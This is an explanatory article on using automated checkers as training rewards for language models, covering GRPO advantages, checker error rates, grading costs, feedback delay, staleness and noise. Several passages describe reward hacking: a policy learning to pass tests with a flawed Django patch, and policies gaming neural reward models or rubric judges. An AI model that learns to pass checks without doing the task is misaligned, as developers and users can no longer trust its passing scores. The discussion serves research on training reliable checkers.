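# What makes a task's verification usable as a training signal

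## What reinforcement learning asks of a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) further trains language models that have already learned to predict text. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores every attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a much simpler function that tests whether an answer matches the known one or satisfies a stated constraint.

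Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using such rewards to train a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Most papers call the scoring program a "verifier". "Checker" is the safer word, because a program can give a passing score that isn't good evidence that the task was done.

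Bug repair is a convenient example because software projects already contain the checks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such tasks, built from cases in the history of popular Python projects where a developer fixed a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. Each task consists of the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix, and the tests serve as the checker. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the developers' fixes change about 33 of them. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails on the buggy code and passes once the developer's fix is in. A median of 51 further tests, called pass-to-pass tests, check that the rest of the program still works.

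The example used below is a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's attempts to fix it. A function should have raised an error when it received an argument of the wrong type. The model's first patch checked the type only if the argument was "truthy", which in Python excludes an empty list, so an empty list raised no error. Changing the condition to "is not None" fixed this.

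### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy, and for any task it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Each training step starts by sampling several outputs for the same task. Each output is called a rollout and is one complete attempt. On a coding task, the model reads the issue, opens files, edits code, perhaps runs something, and submits a patch. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a method for training coding agents, every attempt begins from the project's original state and ends when the checker has evaluated the patch. Without that reset, one attempt would start with another's edits and the scores would not be comparable.

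A harness then applies each patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe for software agents as a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A patch that passes 51 of 52 tests therefore gets 0, the same as an empty patch.

A raw score of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the algorithm how strongly to react. Success on an easy bug means little, and on a bug that the model almost never fixes it means a lot. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by comparing each rollout with the others for the same task. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trained a second network of about the policy's own size to estimate how well an attempt should have gone. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Write $r_i$ for the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ for the average reward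 in its group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage of rollout $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the group has eight rollouts and two patches pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation of a set of ones and zeros with mean $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which here is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing patch gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing patch gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

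The update then raises the probability of the two passing rollouts and lowers that of the other six. Every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. To keep the update small, the algorithm stops rewarding a change once an output's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, and it penalizes the policy for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. The updated policy then produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Real runs process many groups at once. Tao and colleagues used 16 issues with eight rollouts each per update, and DeepSeek-AI used 32 questions with 16 outputs each.

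The formula depends only on differences between rewards within the group. The bug-solving reward in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, but two passes in eight still give +1.73 and −0.58, as they would with rewards of 1 and 0. If all eight patches fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. A single pass in eight gets about +2.65, while in a group with seven passes each pass gets only about +0.38 and the lone failure gets −2.65. Some variants of the algorithm drop the division for this reason but still compare each reward with the rest of the group.

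The formula does not refer to the bug, so the algorithm learns about repairing software only through $r_i$. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

### The intended reward and the checker's reward

Training with a checker involves two rewards. The intended reward is the score the designer would give if they knew for certain whether the attempt met the goal, and the checker's reward is the number training actually uses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended reward as the output of a hypothetical ground-truth verifier, which is usually too resource-intensive to run or impossible to build, so an imperfect verifier that needs fewer resources replaces it.

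An expert who read all eight patches might find that the tests misjudged two of them. One of the two that passed has the truthiness mistake, which the hidden tests miss because they never pass in an empty list. This is a false positive, a wrong attempt that the checker accepts. One of the six that failed is a sound repair, but its error message differs by a word from the one a test requires. This is a false negative, a right attempt that the checker rejects. Two patches are correct and two pass, so the pass rate is accurate and doesn't reveal either error. But the faulty patch receives +1.73 instead of −0.58, and the sound one receives −0.58 instead of +1.73.

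The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, here one in six, and the false-negative rate is the share of right attempts that it rejects, here one in two. Youden's index, $J$, is one minus the sum of the two rates. Both rates depend on what the designer chooses to count as right. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that reaches the correct answer to a mathematics problem through invalid steps. Accepting that attempt is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only a correct answer.

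The more important distinction is between random and systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given whether the attempt is correct, it doesn't depend on the task or on what the model wrote. A test server that crashes on one run in fifty, whatever the patch contains, produces random false negatives. Systematic errors do depend on the task or on what the model wrote. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty list will always accept a patch whose only fault is mishandling one.

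During training, the rate of random error stays constant because no change in the model's behaviour can affect it, but the rate of systematic error can change a lot, since the policy may learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers the error. A systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The truthiness mistake is a plausible candidate because it is natural to write in Python, so some rollouts will contain it before training has reinforced it. A flaw in the test suite that only a bizarre patch could trigger may do no harm during an entire run.

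### Kinds of checker

Test suites are one of four common designs, and each has its own characteristic way of being wrong.

Answer matchers are the simplest checkers. The model puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and a program extracts it, tidies it up and compares it with an answer key. Matchers usually fail by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. For example, a matcher that compares strings will treat "0.5" as different from "1/2". On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based matcher in the survey by Gupta and Joshi had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives.

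A test suite runs the attempt and checks only how the code behaves on the inputs that somebody thought to include. It tends to err by accepting incorrect code, for the reason the Django patch illustrates. The quality of the tests depends heavily on who writes them. Tao and colleagues had an off-the-shelf Qwen model write tests for known bugs, and only 22.2% of its attempts yielded a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference repair. A test that fails on the reference repair will also reject correct patches.

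Proof checkers are software that can mechanically confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used Lean to train Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Lean can also check parts of a proof, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this to derive separate rewards for individual tactics, the commands from which a proof is built. Lean is about as close to an infallible checker as the field has, but it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Whoever translates the original problem has to make sure the formal statement matches it, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found vacuous statements and unprovable ones.

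For medical advice or an essay there is no key to match and nothing to execute, so developers use a judging model with a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer, and labels them essential, important, optional or pitfall. A judging model then decides which criteria a response meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn those verdicts into a reward by adding the weights of the desirable criteria that the response meets and of the undesirable ones that it avoids, then dividing by the total weight:

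$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for things to avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something that matters, which even a flawless judge cannot fix. The choice of judge greatly affects how often the first error occurs. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and GPT-OSS-120B had a rate of 4.8%, both measured against the majority view of three stronger models, but GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run. DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had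 seen policies learn to game them in large training runs. It reserved them for qualities such as helpfulness, which rules could not assess.

### Two lists of requirements

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known attempt to say in general terms what makes a task suitable for this kind of training. Wei starts from the fact that many tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties. Everyone agrees what a good solution is (objective truth), checking a solution takes a few seconds (fast), and many solutions can be checked at once (scalable). The result of the check tracks the solution's quality as closely as possible (low noise), and many solutions to one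 problem are easy to rank by quality (continuous reward). Under these conditions, Wei argues, a developer can take many training steps, each with a lot of signal.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a shorter list in November 2025, in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Karpathy's question is how far an AI can "practice" something. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that a great many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that some automated process can score any given attempt. (Longer schemes exist, such as the eight dimensions on which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rate occupational tasks.)

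Some of these items are preconditions and do not distinguish a good checker from a bad one. Without objective truth there is no agreed intended reward, so nobody can say whether a checker has erred. "Rewardable" requires only that a checker exist, so a script that gives a reward of 1 to any patch that compiles would qualify. The remaining items fit fairly well into four properties of a check: cost, delay, noise and reward density. Neither list has a separate item for coverage or resistance to exploitation.

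| Property | The question it answers | Nearest item in Wei | Nearest item in Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | What does one more checked attempt cost? | Scalable | Efficient, resettable |
| Delay | How long after an attempt does its score arrive? | Fast | Efficient |
| Noise | How often is the score wrong by chance? | Low noise | None |
| Reward density | How much does one check reveal about the quality of an attempt? | Continuous reward | None |
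| Coverage | How much of the intended goal does the criterion test? | None of its own | None |
| Resistance to exploitation | Can the policy learn to pass without doing the task? | None of its own | None |

Wei might fairly reply that "low noise" already includes the last two. If a check must correlate tightly with solution quality, then a test suite that ignores half the goal, or one that a model can trick, presumably fails the requirement. Wei also mentions coverage in the essay, remarking that test cases "with ample coverage" make code quick to check.

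The correlation between test results and correctness depends on which attempts are being checked. Suppose an untrained model writes 100 patches for the Django bug: 30 are right and pass, 68 are wrong and fail, and 2 have the empty-list fault and pass. Test results match correctness for 98 of the 100 patches, which would ordinarily count as low noise. If training then reinforces every patch that passes, the mix might shift to 30 right, 30 failing and 40 with the empty-list fault. The match drops to 60 in 100, even though the tests have not changed. The tests missed the empty-list fault from the start, but the first 100 patches could not show how much that would matter, because it depended on what the policy would learn to write.

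## Cost and delay: how many checks a training run can afford

A policy learns only from attempts that someone or something has checked, so the price and speed of a check limit how long training can go on. The number of checks is a simple product. A run that makes $U$ updates, each on $P$ tasks with $G$ rollouts per task, needs

$$N = U \times P \times G$$

checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in *DeepSeek-R1* that learned from automatic checks alone, went through 10,400 updates with 32 questions each and 16 outputs per question, which makes 5,324,800 checks. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, give figures for other systems. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, needed about 4.9 million games, and AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems.

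The close match between the Go program and the language model is probably a coincidence, since AlphaGo Zero started from random play and DeepSeek's model had already learned from an enormous amount of text. Small runs can use far fewer checks. The medical experiments described below used 96,000 (100 updates of 120 tasks, with eight rollouts per task). For a large run, a few million is a fair working figure. With five million checks, one cent per check adds up to $50,000, and one second per check adds up to 58 days if the checks run one after another.

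### Building a checker and running it

Part of the bill does not depend on the number of checks. If building the checker costs $F$ and each check costs $c$, the total is

$$C = F + cN$$

For test suites, $F$ can be the larger part. DeepSeek-AI collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. It then ran submissions known to be correct and discarded any tests they failed, since those tests had to be invalid. From the remaining tests, it kept sets that caught the faults in submissions known to be wrong. The method needs a stock of right and wrong human solutions for every problem, which contest sites have but most software projects do not.

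Once the tests exist, running them is cheap. If the 52 tests for the Django bug take a minute on a processor core that rents for five cents an hour, running them all five million times would cost about $4,200. Building the tests can cost much more per check, because each task needs its own tests and a training run returns to the same task only a few times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training went over its questions 1.6 times, so each question received about 26 checks on average. At that rate, a test suite that cost $5 to build would add about 20 cents to each check, over 200 times the cost of machine time in the Django example.

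A trained reward model has a large $F$ of a different kind. DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs of answers to train its helpfulness reward model. If the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors, the developer also has to pay for retraining. With an off-the-shelf judge and a rubric, most of the cost shifts to $c$, because the judge has to evaluate each attempt separately.

### Cheap and expensive judges

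Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether training needs an expensive judge. They screened 52 models as graders and chose 12 to supply rewards. Using GRPO, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with weighted rubrics. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on PRBench, which has rubrics for legal and financial questions. Three leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the trained models on held-out questions. These reference judges supplied no training rewards because grading every rollout with them would have cost too much.

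HealthBench answers in the cost comparison had between 11 and 12 criteria on average. Reference judges graded one criterion per call at medium reasoning effort, while training judges graded up to three per call at low effort. Grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference judge and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a Google model that anyone can download, as the training judge. Opus used only 3.9 times as many tokens, so most of the 296-fold difference comes from the price per token, though the more careful procedure accounts for some of it. In the screening round, where both models graded three criteria per call at low effort, Opus cost about 80 times as much as Gemma.

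The table below scales these prices up. The last row assumes a human expert who needs six minutes per answer and charges $100 an hour.

| Grader | Per 1,000 answers | 96,000 checks | 5 million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reference) | $133.20 | $12,787 | $666,000 |
| GPT-5.5 (reference) | $99.70 | $9,571 | $498,500 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 | $3,850 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 | $2,250 |
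| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.08 | $8 | $400 |
| Human expert (assumed) | $10,000 | $960,000 | $50 million |

At six minutes each, 96,000 answers would also take the expert 9,600 hours, nearly five years of full-time work. Five million would take 250 years. A developer who owns hardware can avoid the per-token prices. Gemma 4 26B grades an answer in about half a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, so 96,000 answers take about 14 chip-hours and five million about 700. All of these figures can rise during a run, because policies often learn to write longer answers and the judge has to read them. In the PRBench runs, the average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to almost the 5,000-token limit.

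Models trained with the cheap judges lost little quality. Plesner and colleagues compared each judge with whichever judge had produced the best-trained model on the same test. Averaged over the medical, legal and financial tests, models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 1.0 point (out of 100) below the best and kept 95% of the available improvement over the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues also tried choosing the cheapest judge that agrees with the reference on at least 80% of criteria. Models trained with judges chosen this way scored an average of 2.7 points below the best. On the full HealthBench test, however, the gap was 6.2 points, and the trained model kept less than half of the available improvement.

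These gaps are distances from the best judge in the pool. Plesner and colleagues trained no model with a reference judge, so nobody knows whether spending $12,787 on grading instead of $43 would have produced a better model. The closest evidence comes from Grok 4.20, which cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B in screening. The model trained with Grok scored one point higher than the one trained with Gemma on the full HealthBench test and two points lower on its hard questions. Plesner and colleagues also singled out Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so hindsight accounts for some of its small gap. They did not repeat runs under controlled conditions to measure how much scores vary by chance, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

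Some cheap judges made the trained model worse. LFM2 24B agreed with the references on about half of the criteria, which is no better than chance. After training with it as the judge, the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 0.08 to 0.03 on the hard HealthBench questions, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. The failure of Qwen3 8B as a judge is more worrying, because its agreement with the references looked fine. On F1, a standard measure that penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected criteria, it scored 0.76 on these questions, the same as Gemma 4 26B. Yet the 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 0.16 to 0.34 with Gemma as the judge and fell to 0.08 with Qwen3 8B. The cause remains unidentified, and the study included no dedicated test for judges that a model learns to fool. Developers can often cut the grading bill by 99%, but choosing the judge takes at least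 one trial training run as well as an agreement score.

### How delay limits the number of updates

Money buys more checks more easily than it buys faster ones. Rozanov and colleagues call the time between an attempt and its score the Feedback Information Loop. Strictly, the loop also includes generating the attempt and using the score, but better hardware and algorithms can shorten both, so the authors count only the check itself. If a check takes time $t$, the developer can run $k$ checks in parallel, and the whole run may last for time $B$, the number of checks available is

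$$M = \frac{kB}{t}$$

Rozanov and colleagues argue that a long loop fundamentally limits methods that learn purely from data, because the best-known successes needed a million checks or more. The second and third columns below show their waiting times. The last column is a further calculation for 650 successive rounds of checking, the number DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed.

| Duration of a check | A million in a row | A thousand in a row | 650 rounds |
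|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days | 17 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1 minute | 694 days | 17 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 42 days | 27 days |
| 1 day | 2,738 years | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 week | 19,165 years | 19 years | 12.5 years |
| 1 month | 83,136 years | 82 years | 54 years |

The figures in the million-check column are so high because they are calculated as if each check, or each batch of checks, starts only when the previous one has finished. DeepSeek-AI instead generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 updates, so 10,400 updates took only 650 rounds of sampling and checking. If every check had taken an hour and the company could have run all 8,192 at once, the checks would have taken 27 days in total. That would be inconvenient for a large laboratory, but hardly a fundamental limit. The delay from slow checks depends on how many rounds must run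 one after another and how many checks can run at the same time, not just on the total number of checks.

Suppose a developer has one-hour checks, 1,000 machines to run them on, and 30 days. Thirty days are 720 hours, so $M = 1{,}000 \times 720 / 1 = 720{,}000$ checks, which is ample for a modest run. If each update has to wait for the results of its own rollouts, however, the number of updates is at most

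$$U = \frac{B}{t} = 720$$

and $k$ has dropped out of the formula. With 10,000 machines the developer gets 7.2 million checks and still only 720 updates, each now based on 10,000 rollouts.

Averaging an update over ten times as many rollouts cuts its random variation by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The extra rollouts also turn up rare successes. If the policy solves a particular bug once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in $M$ attempts is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^M$, which is about 7% for 720 attempts and nearly 100% for 720,000.

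But every rollout in a round comes from the same policy, and no amount of parallel checking lets the policy skip ahead. A model might learn to read the relevant code before editing it, and only then begin to try unusual inputs such as an empty list. If the second habit appears only after 300 updates have strengthened the first, rollouts from the original policy will hardly ever contain it, whether there are a thousand of them or a million. (A developer can take several updates from one round, as DeepSeek-AI did, but all except the first then use rollouts from a slightly older policy.)

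An experiment by Rozanov and colleagues supports their hypothesis only indirectly. They had language models write GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, which take 2 to 30 minutes to check. One version fed the results back to the model for another try. The other also gave it expert advice for whichever stage had failed, such as compiling or running. With GPT-OSS-120B, the advice raised the share of correct kernels from 21% to 33%. The researchers trained no model and did not vary the delay, so the result shows that expert advice helps, but not that slow feedback was the obstacle.

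### Training on late results

Even when a check takes minutes, waiting for results can leave hardware idle for much of a training run. Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on bug-fixing tasks much like the Django one. Each update used 32 tasks with eight rollouts per task. Four graphics processors (GPUs) generated the rollouts, and four others, called the learner, computed the updates. Generating and checking the 256 rollouts took about 650 seconds, and computing the update took another 646 seconds. Because the arrangement was synchronous, the learner's GPUs were idle 49.5% of the time.

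Asynchronous training uses the idle time. The rollout machines keep generating attempts with their latest copy of the policy, while the learner keeps updating the policy from whatever results have arrived. In the bug-fixing experiment, letting results arrive one update late made each step 1.89 times as fast. The drawback is staleness, the number of updates the policy has gone through since it generated a rollout.

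Slow checks make staleness worse. Suppose the developer with 1,000 machines and one-hour checks wants 10,000 updates in the 30 days instead of 720. Each update then gets 72 checks, and a new update has to start every 4.3 minutes. While one check runs, the policy goes through about 14 updates. In general, staleness from checking alone is about $tU/B$, so it grows in proportion to both the duration of a check and the number of updates.

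Stale rollouts cause trouble because the update assumes that the current policy still resembles the one that wrote them. The band that keeps each GRPO update small applies, token by token, to the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability under the current policy}}{\text{probability under the policy that generated the rollout}}$$

and often runs from 0.8 to 1.2. When the two policies have drifted apart, many tokens are already outside the band and teach nothing. Widening the band recovers their signal but permits much larger changes based on old evidence.

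Generating rollouts with an outdated copy of the policy can severely damage training. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two runs of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that differed only in lag, the number of updates before the rollout machines receive a new copy of the policy. With a lag of 1, the evaluation score stayed near 0.30. With a lag of 8, it rose to about 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by update 449. A developer who stopped at the peak would have concluded that the larger lag was better.

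Other experiments found that training suffers at different levels of staleness. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, varied the maximum age of the rollouts they admitted when training Qwen3-8B. Older rollouts slowed early learning, most clearly when the limit was eight updates. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO. Final accuracy barely changed as they lengthened the interval between refreshes from 8 to 64 updates, but it fell from 42.6% to 39.0% at 128.

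The disagreement comes partly from measuring lag in updates, because how far the policy moves also depends on how large those updates are. In Zhang and Zhang's design, rollouts range in age from zero to one less than the interval, so at an interval of 64 the average rollout is about 32 updates old. Yang and colleagues point out that the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This probably affects their model more than it would a simpler one, because their model sends each token through a few of many sub-networks and the two programs can pick different ones. A lag that is safe for one model is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

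### Methods that tolerate staleness

Several methods from 2026 address the problem through the ratio $\rho$. Yang and colleagues narrow the permitted band only for the 10% of tokens in each batch whose $\log \rho$ is furthest from zero. Just above the threshold for that group, they halve the band's width on the side where the token has drifted, and at twice the threshold they cut it to a fifth of its original width. The best version, which also makes the trainer reuse the rollout engine's choice of sub-networks, reached 35.8% on the 2024 AIME at lag 1 and 34.8% at lag 8, and the collapse did not recur.

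Zhang and Zhang remove $\rho$ from the update. They subtract a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each rollout's reward, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the rollout's probabilities under the current policy and a reference copy. Under the policy that best balances high reward against closeness to the reference, every answer to a question has the same adjusted reward. Training therefore pushes the adjusted rewards within each group toward equality, and it can do so whichever policy wrote the answers. Accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the refresh interval grew from 8 to 128 updates. The method depends on replacing the reference copy regularly, every 160 updates by default. With a fixed reference, accuracy was 33.0%.

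Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went furthest, making 1,024 updates from each round of rollouts. At first, as expected, learning levelled off early with the usual band, and started well but then collapsed with a band from 0 to 5. They traced the collapse to failed attempts. If a failed patch for the Django bug begins by opening the wrong file, repeated updates lower the probability of that first step until the policy would almost never take it. The algorithm still keeps lowering the probability of everything that followed, including sensible edits, in a situation the policy now almost never reaches.

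To test this explanation, the researchers looked for tokens in failed attempts whose probability had fallen below a ten-thousandth of its original value. Ignoring only those tokens did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring the tokens after them did. Their method, µ-GRPO, drops the whole failed attempt once such a token appears. It completed 4,096 updates with four rounds of rollouts, while standard GRPO needed 1,024 rounds. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models trained, and took about two-thirds of the time on average.

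This is the most interesting result of the group for slow checks, because four rounds means waiting for results only four times. It also means that more checks have to be done at once. With 128 rollouts per update, the number that Tao and colleagues used for bug repair, one round would contain 131,072 attempts, all of which need checking before the first update of that round. A company can rent many machines for an hour, but few other kinds of checker are as easy to scale up.

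Li and colleagues manage the queue of rollouts without changing the learning algorithm. They divide a rollout's staleness into the part that builds up while the policy is generating it and the part that builds up while it waits for the learner. When finished rollouts pile up, their method discards the surplus, starting with the stalest, but is more lenient with long rollouts if the current policy would still generate much the same text. The method matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. However, managing the queue can do little about a slow checker, because a rollout ages as much during an hour in the test harness as during an hour in the queue, and discarding it afterwards wastes a check that the developer has paid for.

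All four groups tested their methods on mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no time. Their experiments show that a policy can learn from old results, but none involved waiting an hour for a score.

There is also a way to use the waiting time without accepting any staleness. The advantage of a rollout depends on the scores of its whole group, which seems to force the learner to wait for the last one. Kang and colleagues noticed that most of the work does not depend on the other scores. Let $H_i$ be the gradient for rollout $i$, the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that rollout more likely. For a group of $m$ rollouts, the GRPO update is

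$$g = \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{\sum_i r_i H_i - \bar{r} \sum_i H_i}{\sigma}$$

The learner can compute each $H_i$, the step that takes the most compute, and add the result to both sums as soon as rollout $i$ has its own score. Only $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$, which are single numbers, require the whole group's scores. This gives the same update as before, at 1.91 times the speed of the synchronous arrangement.

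Asynchronous training ran at almost the same speed, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much one update of staleness reduces performance. When each model was given 128 GPU-hours, the one trained without staleness solved 2.47 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. A problem counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

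Running checking and learning at the same time can at most halve the time per update, and only when the two take equally long. If every check in this experiment had taken an extra hour, a synchronous step would have lasted about 4,900 seconds, and overlapping all 646 seconds of learner work with checking would have saved 13% of that time.

### Checks that take weeks or years

Long checks are common outside software and mathematics. Rozanov and colleagues estimate that checking a chemical synthesis takes between an hour and several weeks, and that checking a piece of research on language models takes up to several months.

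Suppose a laboratory can run 100 syntheses at once and each takes a week. In a year it completes 5,200 checks in 52 rounds. At that rate, the 96,000 checks in one of the HealthBench runs would take over 18 years. Asynchronous training doesn't help, because the laboratory is short of checks as well as updates. Using a few enormous rounds doesn't help either, because a single round of 131,072 syntheses would keep the 100 reactors busy for 25 years. More reactors would help, but each one costs money to build and every synthesis uses up materials. Simulators are the usual way to get faster answers, but their results may not match the real reaction.

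A clinical trial that establishes whether a new drug works usually takes years. If each trial takes three years, a thirty-year programme has time for only ten successive updates, no matter how many trials it runs in parallel. With 128 rollouts per update, as in bug repair, each update would require 128 trials.

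## Noise: what random errors do to learning

A checker that is fast and cheap to run can still get some scores wrong by chance. Training can work despite more of these errors than one might expect, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### How J scales the signal

Write $c$ for the intended reward of an attempt, which is 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. A wrong attempt passes with probability $a$, so its expected reward is $a$. A right attempt passes with probability $1-b$. One formula covers both cases:

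$$E[r \mid c] = a + (1 - a - b)\,c = a + Jc$$

If a share $s$ of the attempts are right, the group's average reward is $a + Js$ in expectation. GRPO subtracts this average from each attempt's reward:

$$(a + Jc) - (a + Js) = J(c - s)$$

The constant $a$ drops out because every attempt receives it. A perfect checker would give $c - s$, so random errors shrink the average signal to $J$ times its size without changing its direction. Some attempts still get wrong scores, but these errors have no consistent direction and tend to cancel over many attempts.

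GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which affects the size of the signal but not its sign. Within a group, a pass always earns a higher advantage than a failure, and right attempts pass more often than wrong ones whenever $J = (1-b) - a$ is positive. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise multiplies the expected gradient by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the intended rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ is that of the checker's rewards.

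Suppose a bug is so hard that only 2% of the policy's patches are correct, and the checker has a 10% false negative rate and a 5% false positive rate. Of 1,000 patches, 20 are correct, and 18 of those pass. Of the 980 wrong patches, 49 pass. $J$ is 0.85, so the policy still improves, even though only 18 of the 67 rewarded patches, about 27%, are correct.

The reason is that training also learns from the failures. The average reward is 0.067, so before the division by the standard deviation a pass counts for +0.933 and a failure for −0.067. The right patches collect 18 × 0.933 − 2 × 0.067 ≈ +16.7 between them. Now suppose that 100 of the wrong patches share one mistake. Five pass by luck and 95 fail, for a total of 5 × 0.933 − 95 × 0.067 ≈ −1.7, so the mistake becomes less common. The same goes for every other wrong approach, because each passes 5% of the time and the average patch passes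 6.7% of the time. (If all 49 false positives came from a single mistake that the tests never catch, that mistake would collect +45.7, more than the right patches. But that would be a systematic error.)

Learning is slower than you would expect from a $J$ of 0.85, though. The standard deviation is 0.14 for the intended rewards and 0.25 for the checker's, so the expected update is only about 48% as strong as with a perfect checker (0.85 × 0.14/0.25).

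### Three regimes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the course of training. Let $w$ be the share of the policy's attempts at a task that are wrong, and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest version, which treats all right answers as one option and all wrong answers as another,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the policy produces both right and wrong attempts, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero when $J$ is positive, rises toward one when $J$ is negative, and has no tendency to change when $J$ is zero. The factor $w^2(1-w)^2$ is largest when half the attempts are right and zero when all or none are, so a policy that never solves a task cannot start learning it, however good the checker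 is.

When $J$ is positive, noise slows training down but the policy ends up in the same place, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training without noise. This is only a rule of thumb, since in the 2% example a $J$ of 0.85 already halves the speed.

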